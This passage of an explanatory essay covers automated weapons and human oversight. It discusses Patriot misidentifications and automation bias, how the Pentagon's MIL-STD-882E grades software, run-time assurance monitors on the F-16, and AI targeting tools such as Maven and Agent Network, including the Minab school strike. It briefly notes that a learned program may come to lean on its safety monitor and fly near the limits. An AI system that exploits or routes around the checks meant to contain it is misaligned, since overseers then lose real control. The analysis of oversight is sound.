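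### Vigilance and training

Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that they mostly can't. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. They check less as their trust grows, and when something odd happens they first have to work out what the system has been doing. Automation bias, which experiments have also found in other settings, then makes it easier for them to accept the label on the screen.

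Training had made this worse. Hawley quotes a description of the culture in Patriot units as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Soldiers practised routine drills rather than confusing cases, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key posts. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. The developers assumed operators would make up for these errors but never tested whether they could, and information about the errors didn't reach the training courses.

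The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned against relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. One of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

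The Pentagon already required "positive human control" of systems like Patriot, but never clearly defined it. In Hawley's experience, officials considered the rule met if there was "a warm body" at the controls. He argues that a highly automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. This describes the authority of Patriot's software in 2003 well, because crews had a working button for stopping a launch but not enough reason to press it.

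### What changed afterwards

The quickest change came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force, which had operational control, barred Patriot crews from firing without specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that getting permission can take longer than a ballistic missile attack allows, so the rule practically removed Patriot from the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one. Similar limits were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

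The Army also rewrote much of the software and tried a new fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters. People there would have a wider view of the battle than the two soldiers in a van who had been running each battery's engagements. The results of the first operational test, in 2006, were discouraging. Hawley reports that training for it had gone badly and that shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The request to release the new software barely addressed these problems.

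By 2017 instructors were teaching crews that the system could be wrong and showing them how to question its labels, and a longer chain of people oversaw each decision to fire. But the courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they mastered this one. Hawley adds that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### Parnas's claim and the record

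Nobody built SDI as Reagan described it, so Parnas's main claim has never been tested directly. Patriot's nine interceptions in 2003 do count against a broader version of the claim, that software can't be trusted with missile defence at all. But by then Patriot had been in service for 19 years, used in one war and upgraded repeatedly. Parnas had said that software becomes reliable through this kind of use and repair, and he objected to a system that would have to work the first time.

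The failures fit his argument rather well. The software misclassified a Tornado as a missile and treated interference as a target. Both errors occurred in conditions the designers had not allowed for, even though the Army could test Patriot against real aircraft. The coalition's own jets and radars created those conditions, without any deception by the enemy.

Tests exposed Patriot's misclassifications before the war, but the Army didn't act on them. McCarthy didn't discuss this problem, which makes his faith in testing look weaker. Better simulation would have helped only if someone had been willing to delay the system because of the results. The decentralised design also looks less attractive in crowded airspace. Batteries that depend mainly on their own data are easier to test, but in 2003 their isolation left crews without information that might have revealed a misclassification.

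Parnas said little about the people around the software except that they would have no time to intervene. The Vincennes crew misread correct data. A rule that allowed fire only at fast, descending aircraft would not have matched the airliner's recorded flight, so stricter software might have protected it better than the crew did. This is a fair argument for using software to check a human decision to fire, which is different from letting software fire alone.

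### Present American plans

In January 2025 President Trump revived something like Reagan's ambition when he ordered work on a national missile shield, now known as Golden Dome. It is meant to include interceptors in orbit that can hit missiles during the boost phase. Public descriptions give little detail about how much authority to fire its software will have, but the boost phase lasts only a few minutes, which leaves people little time to decide.

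A missile's boost phase lasts only several minutes, and much of that is spent detecting the launch and flying an interceptor to the missile. The Eastport Study Group calculated that a weapon platform with a range of 2,000 kilometres covers about 2.5 percent of the Earth, so only a small part of the fleet could reach missiles launched from one place. Those platforms would have to launch their interceptors promptly. A commander might have time to switch the defence on, but probably not to examine each launch.

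The old argument that defensive weapons need less human control is also weaker for orbital interceptors. A Patriot battery fires at something that seems to be coming towards it. An orbital interceptor would attack a rocket that was still climbing, possibly above another country's territory, before anyone could be sure where it was going. If the rocket were carrying a satellite, the other country could reasonably regard the interception as an attack.

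Soldiers have more time to authorise a launch of the system's interceptors in Alaska and California, which aim to hit warheads during the 20 to 30 minutes that the warheads coast through space. Software still has to track the objects, judge which are warheads and calculate where to send each interceptor, so the soldiers approve a plan that they couldn't have produced or fully checked by hand.

For Patriot, the Army is introducing the Integrated Battle Command System, a network that combines data from many radars and lets a crew launch at a target its own radar can't see. This should help with the isolation that the Defense Science Board criticised. A crew could check whether a second radar had detected a suspicious track, and a false track caused by interference at one site would be easier to spot. But as with nuclear warnings, a mistake in the shared software could put the same wrong label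 on every crew's screen.

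## Grading and fencing software: the US safety standard and the F-16's automatic recovery

Engineers who build a system like Patriot can't check every program in it with the same care. A fault in the software that fires a missile could kill someone within seconds, while a fault in the maintenance log would mostly inconvenience mechanics. Under the Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, engineers therefore grade each software function, and developers must do more analysis and testing on those that control more or could do greater harm.

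Most of the work under the US safety standard takes place before the software enters service. Run-time assurance limits a complex program while it is running. A small, well-checked program monitors the complex one and takes over when it is about to cross a limit. The US Air Force uses this method to keep its F-16 fighters from flying into the ground.

### Severity without a probability

Safety engineers normally judge a hazard by how bad the accident would be and how likely it is. The US standard, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), has four classes of severity. A catastrophic accident is one that could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. A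 marginal one could make someone miss at least one day of work or do at least $100,000 of damage, and anything smaller is negligible.

Likelihood is much harder to judge for software, because nobody knows how often a program will receive an input that its programmers handled wrongly. The standard calls estimating the probability "difficult at best" and rules out using historical data, so engineers instead look at how much the software controls.

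*MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), a safety engineer's summary of the procedure, divides it into four steps. Engineers identify a hazard, judge how much control the software has over it, combine that with the hazard's severity to get a grade, and check whether the developers have done the work required for that grade.

### Five degrees of control

"Autonomous" software controls potentially dangerous hardware, and nothing can detect a fault and intervene before an accident. "Semi-autonomous" software also controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. Software is also semi-autonomous if it displays information that requires an operator to take a set action immediately, and a wrong or late display would allow an accident.

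"Redundant fault tolerant" software either gives a command that a "control entity" must complete, with several independent mechanisms guarding against each hazardous condition, or supplies information for critical decisions, with similar safeguards. "Influential" software gives an operator information for decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident. Software with "no safety impact" doesn't control anything dangerous, or produce or carry information that matters for safety.

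These categories come close to measuring software authority, because they depend on whether anyone or anything can stop the software in time. But the standard's list of definitions doesn't include "control entity". The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) uses a similar term, "authorized entity", for either an operator or a "control element", because people may hand full control to the machine. If engineers read "control entity" the same way, a second program could complete the command without any human involvement.

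The matrix below combines control with severity. Grade 1 is the strictest.

| Control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For grade 1, developers must analyse the requirements, the architecture, the design and the code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. They may skip the code analysis for grade 2, and both the code and design analyses for grade 3. Grade 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and grade 5 requires nothing.

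The standard lets the Pentagon field software with a poor grade, even if it is fully autonomous, as long as the developers do the required work or a senior official accepts the risk. If the developers leave grade 1 work unfinished, the programme manager must record a high risk, then either pay for the work or ask the proper authority to accept the risk. A representative of the system's users must also agree to any high or serious risk.

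The amount of work also depends on the contract. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) warns that a programme will probably fall short of the safety requirements if its contract doesn't spell out the software safety tasks. The buyer and the developer may adapt the detailed list if both approve. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises MIL-STD-882E for barely defining specific measures for each level of risk, and proposes borrowing from ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars.

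### One tracking function, graded three ways

Suppose a program tracks aircraft and labels some of them hostile. A wrong label could get someone killed, so the severity is catastrophic however the armed forces use the program.

In the first version, the program fires a missile by itself and nobody has time to stop it. This is autonomous software, and it gets grade 1.

In the second version, an operator must press a button to confirm each shot. This software is probably best classed as "semi-autonomous", which gets grade 1 in the catastrophic column, the same as software that fires alone. Developers might claim that the operator's confirmation makes it redundant fault tolerant, which would give it grade 2 and spare them the code analysis. But that category assumes redundant sources of safety information and independent protection against each hazard, and an operator who sees only the program's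 own label provides neither.

The third version only displays the tracks, and the crew aims and fires with separate equipment. On a strict reading of the standard, the display gets grade 2 if the crew has enough independent ways to check it, and perhaps grade 1 if the crew must react to it immediately. On that reading it does not qualify as "influential" software, which is grade 3, because the definition of that category refers to "safety-related" information, a term the standard uses only for marginal or negligible accidents. A label on this display could lead the crew to shoot down an airliner, which is a far more serious accident.

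| Version | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fires by itself | Grade 1 | Grade 1 |
| Fires after a person confirms | Grade 2 | Grade 1 |
| Only displays | Grade 3 | Grade 2, or perhaps 1 |

The standard makes the lenient reading of the third version easy to adopt, because its matrix has a box for influential software with catastrophic results, which would be empty if the definitions were consistent.

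### How much credit a check deserves

Engineers can lower a grade by adding checks that don't depend on the software. Smith (2018) tries to quantify this in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, which presents a personal view, not the Pentagon's. A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. If several independent failures must occur together, engineers multiply their probabilities.

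Since nobody can estimate how often the software fails, Smith assumes that it always does. He assumes that a hardware safeguard fails one time in 10,000 and an operator one time in 1,000.

| What stands between the software and the accident | Probability of the accident |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| One operator | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two hardware safeguards | 1 in 100 million |
| Three hardware safeguards | 1 in a trillion |

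The tracking program could have two such safeguards. One circuit might block the launch unless a separate radar measured a speed that no airliner can reach, and another might block it unless the launcher pointed into an agreed sector. If the safeguards covered every way the program could cause a wrongful shot, engineers could justify moving the program from autonomous to redundant fault tolerant, and from grade 1 to grade 2. The lower grade would be reasonable because each circuit can stop a launch even when the program is completely wrong.

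Smith recommends adding hardware controls or operator checks when developers want a lower category, and notes that a lower category may save money on tasks such as code analysis. The possible saving also gives developers a motive to claim credit for weak checks.

The arithmetic is less helpful for telling the categories apart. Smith's examples of semi-autonomous and redundant software can both have two safeguards, and the probability is then one in 100 million in both cases. He also models an accidental launch from a fictitious launcher. The probability is about one in a million if all the software fails, but about four in a trillion, some 270,000 times lower, if each software failure has a probability of one in ten. A tenfold reduction in each failure's probability can have that effect only if the model multiplies at least six software failures together as though they were independent. Programs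 that share code, data or designers often fail together, so the lower number isn't believable.

The same problem affects human confirmation. The probability of a wrongful shot is

P(program is wrong) × P(operator approves, given that the program is wrong).

A rested operator might press the wrong button about once in 1,000 times, but that rate is a poor guide to how often an operator accepts a false label. Suppose the program labels one friendly aircraft in 10,000 as hostile. If the operator approves one in 1,000 of those labels, the system shoots at one friendly aircraft in 10 million. If a hurried operator approves half of them, it shoots at one in 20,000. If the operator approves nine out of ten, it shoots at about one in 11,000, which is almost as many as it would without confirmation.

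A hurried confirmation by someone looking at the same screen therefore deserves hardly any credit. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a button to press, but they had only a few seconds to decide and were shown a wrong label. An operator deserves more credit if they have a second source of information, enough time to use it, and a record of rejecting false labels planted by testers.

The standard supports this scepticism. It ranks ways to reduce a risk: remove the hazard, alter the design, add a protective device, give a warning, and only then rely on procedures and training. A rule that someone must press "confirm" is mostly a procedure, and engineers should avoid depending on procedures and training alone when an accident could be catastrophic or critical.

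The standard's 2012 text also contains an error about urgent displays, in the assumption that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for the operator to respond. Taken literally, this means the operator has no time to spare and may have too little, so the intended meaning must have been the reverse.

### The revision in force

The Pentagon has amended the 2012 standard but doesn't seem to have replaced it. It issued Change 1 on 27 September 2023 to bring civilian harm into safety reviews, according to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023). Officials wanted reviewers of future weapons to consider features such as the ability to abort an attack after launch or adjust the size of the explosion. Hales doesn't list any changes to the software categories or the matrix.

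The Pentagon also considered adopting a standard from outside government. Its working group identified 31 candidates, found only one worth a full evaluation, and rejected it partly because it gave too little guidance on analysing hazards that involve hardware, software and people.

DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reports that the group had found 62 gaps in the existing standard by October 2024. A new version, 882F, would follow only if the group recommended a revision and a senior council approved it. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists Change 1 as the most current version, and a U.S. Air Force supplement of 1 May 2026 still cites Change 1.

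That supplement also changes some risk labels for one test centre, where a risk that the standard calls "serious" becomes "medium". The centre may have sound reasons for this, but an official comparing two reports would need to know which scale each uses.

### How run-time assurance works

A run-time assurance system has a complex program that does the main job, a monitor that measures what is happening, and a simple backup that can bring the machine to safety. A switch gives control of the machine to either the complex program or the backup.

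The backup must take over while it can still keep the machine out of danger, so many times a second the monitor calculates the path the machine would follow if the backup took over immediately. If this path stays clear of danger by a good margin, the complex program keeps control. When the margin is nearly gone, the switch hands control to the backup.

Engineers can then concentrate their proofs and tests on the monitor, the backup and the switch. The complex program can be too large to check fully, and can even behave absurdly, as long as these smaller parts work. The sensors must also be accurate, the calculation must match how the machine moves, and the complex program must have no way to bypass the switch. Under the Pentagon's standard, such a monitor could count as an independent safety mechanism and lower the complex program's grade. The monitor's developers would then have to check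 it very carefully, since lives would depend on it.

Like the design of nuclear strong links, this approach makes safety depend on a small part that engineers can understand, but here that part is usually itself software.

### The F-16's automatic recovery

In the F-16, the monitor mostly guards against crashes caused by the pilot. Pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, and some have flown into the ground while disoriented, distracted or concentrating on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA to prevent these crashes.

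The software takes the aircraft's position and motion from its navigation equipment. It has a digital map of the terrain and a model of how the aircraft can manoeuvre. It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery, and scans the terrain around that path. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

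A simplified calculation for flat ground shows how late it can wait. Suppose the aircraft dives at speed v and angle a, and the pull begins after a delay of t seconds. Gravity cancels up to 1 g of the pull, leaving at least 4 g to curve the path upwards. The height needed is then

v × t × sin a + v² × (1 − cos a) / 4g + a safety margin.

At 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, the aircraft loses 125 metres of height during a one-second delay and about 214 metres during the pull-up. It must therefore start the recovery at about 340 metres plus the margin. Without a recovery, an aircraft at 340 metres would hit the ground in 2.7 seconds. The real system also has to allow for hills, changing speed and the time it takes to roll the aircraft upright.

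The designers of the F-16's automatic recovery system gave it three priorities, in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would distrust or disable a system that kept pulling them away from the ground. The software waits until the last moment to act, which avoids most unnecessary interventions but leaves little room for a bad measurement.

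The software starts the recovery on its own, and the pilot can override it. This puts the pilot on the loop, which is usually a weak safeguard when time is short. It works well here because the software takes the safe action by default, even if the pilot is unconscious.

### Its record

Air Combat Command reports that the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure before development testing ended in 2010. If those recoveries were independent and typical of service, they show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate was below about one in 560. That is good evidence, but the bound is far looser than the one-in-a-million limits for nuclear weapons.

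The Air Force began using the automatic recovery system on F-16s in late 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training flight over the United States. The software rolled the aircraft upright, and the pilot regained consciousness and pulled harder to help the recovery. In 2001, Major Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer died in the crash of an aircraft without the system, according to Air Force Reserve Command. Lieutenant Colonel Chris Keithley, who later commanded George's squadron, said that an automatic recovery could have saved them.

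By July 2020 the system had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, puts the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Its Israeli branch gives the same numbers in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, which also reports that Israel is preparing to install the system. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the American version is still getting upgrades.

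The system's failures are harder to count than its saves. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2016 that test pilots were still trying out fixes for problems found in service, but it didn't say what the problems were. Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Research Laboratory report saves without also reporting how many ground collisions the system failed to prevent or how often it took over without good reason. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes, but a list of saves can't confirm that percentage.

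The system has a strong record despite those gaps. Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot at the laboratory, says it has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the Air Force F-16 models that first received it. It can still fail if the navigation data or the map is badly wrong, or if an aircraft gets into a position where a 5 g pull would come too late.

### Why "unlawful target" is harder to compute

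The ground is an unusually easy hazard for software to guard against. It does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and everyone agrees that aircraft should avoid hitting it. The monitor can calculate the danger from a few measurements. Its safe action, pulling up, is also nearly always harmless because it seldom does more than interrupt a manoeuvre.

Collisions between aircraft are harder to prevent because other aircraft move, so each one has to send its position and speed to the rest. The laboratory has developed software that would prevent these collisions with a similar last-moment manoeuvre, and flight-tested it successfully in 2017. Engineers knew how to calculate the danger, but the laboratory found that the aircraft lacked a data link fast enough, and with the right encryption, to supply the data reliably.

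They also lack the calculation for an unlawful target. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. It also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A camera can measure a truck's size and speed, but whether a commander may attack it can depend on who is inside, what they intend, and how much destroying it would help.

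Whether a target is hostile can also change in seconds. The Department of Defense's guide to unmanned systems warns that a weapon without direct human control might strike a target that is no longer hostile, when a person could have noticed the change and held fire. A monitor that detected such changes would have to recognise a raised hand, a white flag or an abandoned gun, in smoke and from a distance. It would be about as complex as the targeting software it checks, so engineers could no longer claim that it was a simple part they fully understood.

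Writing a rule for excessive harm would be harder still. Programmers could give the monitor a limit on expected civilian deaths, but someone would have to choose the number, and the law requires weighing those deaths against a military advantage that officers may judge differently. There isn't always an obvious safe action either. Holding fire protects the people near the target but may leave others under attack. If the attack is called off after launch, the weapon needs somewhere harmless to come down.

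A monitor can still enforce some useful limits. It could block a launch if the predicted impact point was outside an approved area or within 500 metres of a listed hospital, or if the permitted period had ended. These rules depend on positions, times and records, so engineers can test them thoroughly.

Such rules would prevent some unlawful attacks, along with some lawful ones. But the weapon could satisfy every rule and still hit people it should have spared, such as a family walking through the approved area, or doctors and patients who had moved into a school that morning. Commanders would be wrong to describe the monitor as a check on lawfulness, because it can't judge whether an attack is lawful.

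### Monitors for software that learns

Run-time assurance is attractive for machine learning because the monitor works even if nobody understands the program it watches. A program trained to fly may turn left for no reason anyone can identify, but the monitor can still measure the aircraft's height and its distance from other aircraft.

The Pentagon's standard is less suited to learned software. It defines software as both instructions and data, so the fitted numbers in a trained model count as software. But the code analysis required for grade 1 would reveal little about how such a model would respond to an unusual aircraft. DeLuca and Vega list the Pentagon's AI office among the participants in the working group on the standard, but don't say whether any of the 62 gaps concern machine learning.

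The nearest example in the air is the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software trained by machine learning can fly with safety pilots on board. MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack* reports that the software evaded a surface-to-air missile in early 2026, but the article's summary says the missile was simulated. MiGFlug is a commercial site, not an official source, so its details need some caution.

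It also reports that in more than 60 flights since December 2022, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disconnects the software. That record is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with pilots needing the switch once in every 20 flights. The tests also kept changing, so an uneventful early flight is weak evidence of how safely the software would handle a later dogfight.

According to MiGFlug, the aircraft flew nose to nose with a piloted F-16 at distances down to 2,000 feet and speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in just over a second. A safety pilot could hardly recognise a mistake and take over in that time, so protection has to come from rules that keep the aircraft apart or from a fast automatic monitor.

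A monitor may also change how the learned program behaves. If engineers train the program with the monitor switched on, it may learn to rely on the backup and fly close to the limits all the time. The backup would then have to intervene much more often than its designers expected. Engineers can check for this by running the program in a simulator with the monitor disconnected and counting how often the aircraft crashes.

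The guarantee is weakest when the monitor needs machine learning to detect the danger. Engineers can calibrate the instruments that measure height, but the monitor may rely on an image-recognition model to detect people on a runway. If the model misses them, the monitor will treat a path through them as safe.

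## AI targeting tools: software that advises but does not decide

Software that only informs people can get a milder grade under the Pentagon's safety standard, because it can't fire anything itself. The Maven Smart System, the main American targeting software, is supposed to work this way. It finds possible targets and helps plan strikes, and people approve them. In 2026 the United States used it in a war with Iran, at a pace that raised doubts about how much those people could check.

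### From raw imagery to an approved strike

Project Maven began in 2017, when analysts could spend sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat, according to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer in his testimony to Congress, *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026). Engineers trained image-recognition models to search the video and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. This helped less than they had hoped, because analysts still had to move between eight unconnected screens and many PowerPoint slides. So the engineers built one program for the whole job. The data company Palantir now supplies it.

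Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in a single display, and its models mark possible targets. ABC 17 News describes a demonstration in which Stanley showed how these then move into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. The software can also suggest which targets to hit first and which munitions to use. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that a planner puts the strike together by clicking and dragging, which takes minutes instead of hours or days.

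Maven also uses Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, which has since fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use. Accounts of Claude's role differ. Albergotti's sources say it scans and summarises documents. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that it ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The second role would give it much more influence, because a lawyer who receives a finished argument for a strike has less reason to work through the facts independently.

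People do more of the work when they choose a target in advance. Analysts add it to a list that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has built up over decades. Military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If the reviewers notice anything odd, they can have software compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. A commander then decides. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a statement broadcast by Democracy Now! that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when.

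Maven's image recognition is less accurate than human analysts, which is a good reason to keep them. Military Times, citing Pentagon data from 2024, puts Maven's accuracy at roughly 60 percent and the analysts' at 84 percent, though the models may have improved since. An analyst who looks only at what Maven flags can reject false targets but will still miss the real ones it fails to flag.

Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that Maven had more than 50,000 users. He describes Maven as a single display for everyone from operators in the field to the president. By September the number of users had passed 100,000, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

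### Agents that search without being asked

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which adds AI agents to this system. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes a series of steps towards a goal without waiting for an instruction at each one. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir is supplying part of Agent Network, and a smaller company, Lumbra, provides software that coordinates the agents.

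An analyst can use Maven to search for a missile launcher. The main change with agents is that they can start the work themselves, flagging something that deserves attention and giving a commander a list of responses before anyone has asked. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the agents will recommend courses of action, and their first uses include "predictive targeting".

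The Department of War states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. MeriTalk describes people as having "supervisory roles", which could mean much less control. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) and AI that controls it. That distinction is clear enough at the moment of firing, but it is harder to apply when an agent discards twenty options and a commander picks from the remaining three.

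### The doctrine revised in April 2026

Two months before the announcement, the Pentagon had revised its doctrine on targeting, the official procedures for deciding what to fire at. It did not publish the new version, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future describes current systems as "human in the loop", "in which a human initiates actions". It describes a future move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

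This is usually called a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. But "initiates actions" is vague, because it covers both starting a search of satellite images and starting an attack. Agent Network already seems to do the first. The doctrine appears to allow for both eventually, and the extracts in the report don't give a point at which a person would still have to approve.

The doctrine warns the armed forces against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". It also says that relying exclusively on AI poses "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use.

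When Bloomberg asked for comment, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the new chapter is about the future. The reply also covers only "critical" decisions, which might not include choosing which of 5,000 buildings a commander sees first.

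### The strike on the school in Minab

People on both sides of this argument cite an American attack on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN-backed mission counted 157 deaths, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. About 120 of the dead were children.

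The school building had once been part of the base. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 someone fenced it off, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. The school had been online for years, and satellite images that anyone could obtain showed its purpose. Stanley confirmed in testimony that American forces used Maven throughout the campaign. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

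The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what is known about the decision comes from unnamed officials. According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base, and Central Command officers reportedly produced coordinates from that record without checking it against current imagery. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

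Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reportedly considered the site, and their confidence that it was military stayed high throughout. If five reviewers each used different evidence and had an even chance of noticing a wrong label, only one wrong label in 32 would get past all of them. But if all five read the same outdated record, they could approve almost every wrong label, and a sixth reviewer would hardly help.

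Accounts differ on how much Maven contributed. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people, arguing that the target came from an old list and that AI might well have spotted the school. In September, officials told Bloomberg that some of Central Command's staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the stronger claim that Maven recommended the school as a target.

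These accounts may be compatible. Analysts could have put the compound on the list years earlier, and Maven could then have ranked it for the opening attack, which some people would call a recommendation. The old record would still have been what identified the building as military. If so, a database entry influenced the strike more than any AI did, and a ban on machine learning would not have corrected that entry. But Maven could have made the error more dangerous by helping planners prepare 1,000 strikes at once and by giving reviewers the impression that the data had already been checked.

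Nobody outside the inquiry can say whether Maven displayed any warning about the site, whether a reviewer asked for the comparison of satellite images, or how long each reviewer spent on the target. The Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). As of 22 November, the Pentagon had still not given a cause, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relayed an article from The Atlantic. Without relying on the Pentagon's report, the UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

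### Seconds per decision

At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The headline of Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, puts the worry in terms of speed, which is something one can calculate:

seconds per review = 3,600 × reviewers on duty ÷ (targets per hour × reviews per target).

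A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour. The number of people who reviewed them is not public. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Based on that figure, this example assumes 20 reviewers working in two shifts of ten, who do nothing else and take no breaks.

| Targets to review | Time available | Reviews per target | Time per review |
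|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 hours | 1 | 14 minutes |
| 1,000 | 24 hours | 5 | 2 minutes 53 seconds |
| 3,000, of which 1,000 are struck | 24 hours | 5 | 58 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 5 | 8 minutes 38 seconds |

Officials told Bloomberg that staff had to assess and approve the targets within days after negotiations with Iran collapsed, so the last row is probably closest to Minab. A reviewer with eight minutes can read a file but probably can't find out that it is wrong.

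If 20 people do the work of 2,000, each target gets one hundredth of the human time it used to get. People presumably spent much of the lost time copying data between systems, and losing that is fine, but they may have spent some of it looking at the target.

A small team could have checked the sites thoroughly. Suppose someone needs 20 minutes to compare old and new satellite images of a site and search for it online. A thousand sites would take 333 hours. Ten people working in two 12-hour shifts of five could finish in just under three days, while one person working 12 hours a day would need four weeks. ProPublica reports that the Trump administration's cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, though it refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. According to the Bloomberg investigation, nobody from the team reviewed the school.

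Five reviewers on duty around the clock could also have kept up with the rest of the war. GovCIO Media's *DOW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation* gives 13,000 targets over 38 days, or 342 a day, and five people spending 20 minutes on each target can check 360 a day. The opening assault was the exception, and spreading it out would have given up some of its surprise.

Targeting software can lower the error rate and still increase the number of mistaken strikes. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which can cause terrible accidents and still be safer than human drivers, but he also points out that automation allows more strikes. If software halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong people but let a force carry out ten times as many strikes, five times as many would hit the wrong people.

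### Israel's Lavender and the Gospel

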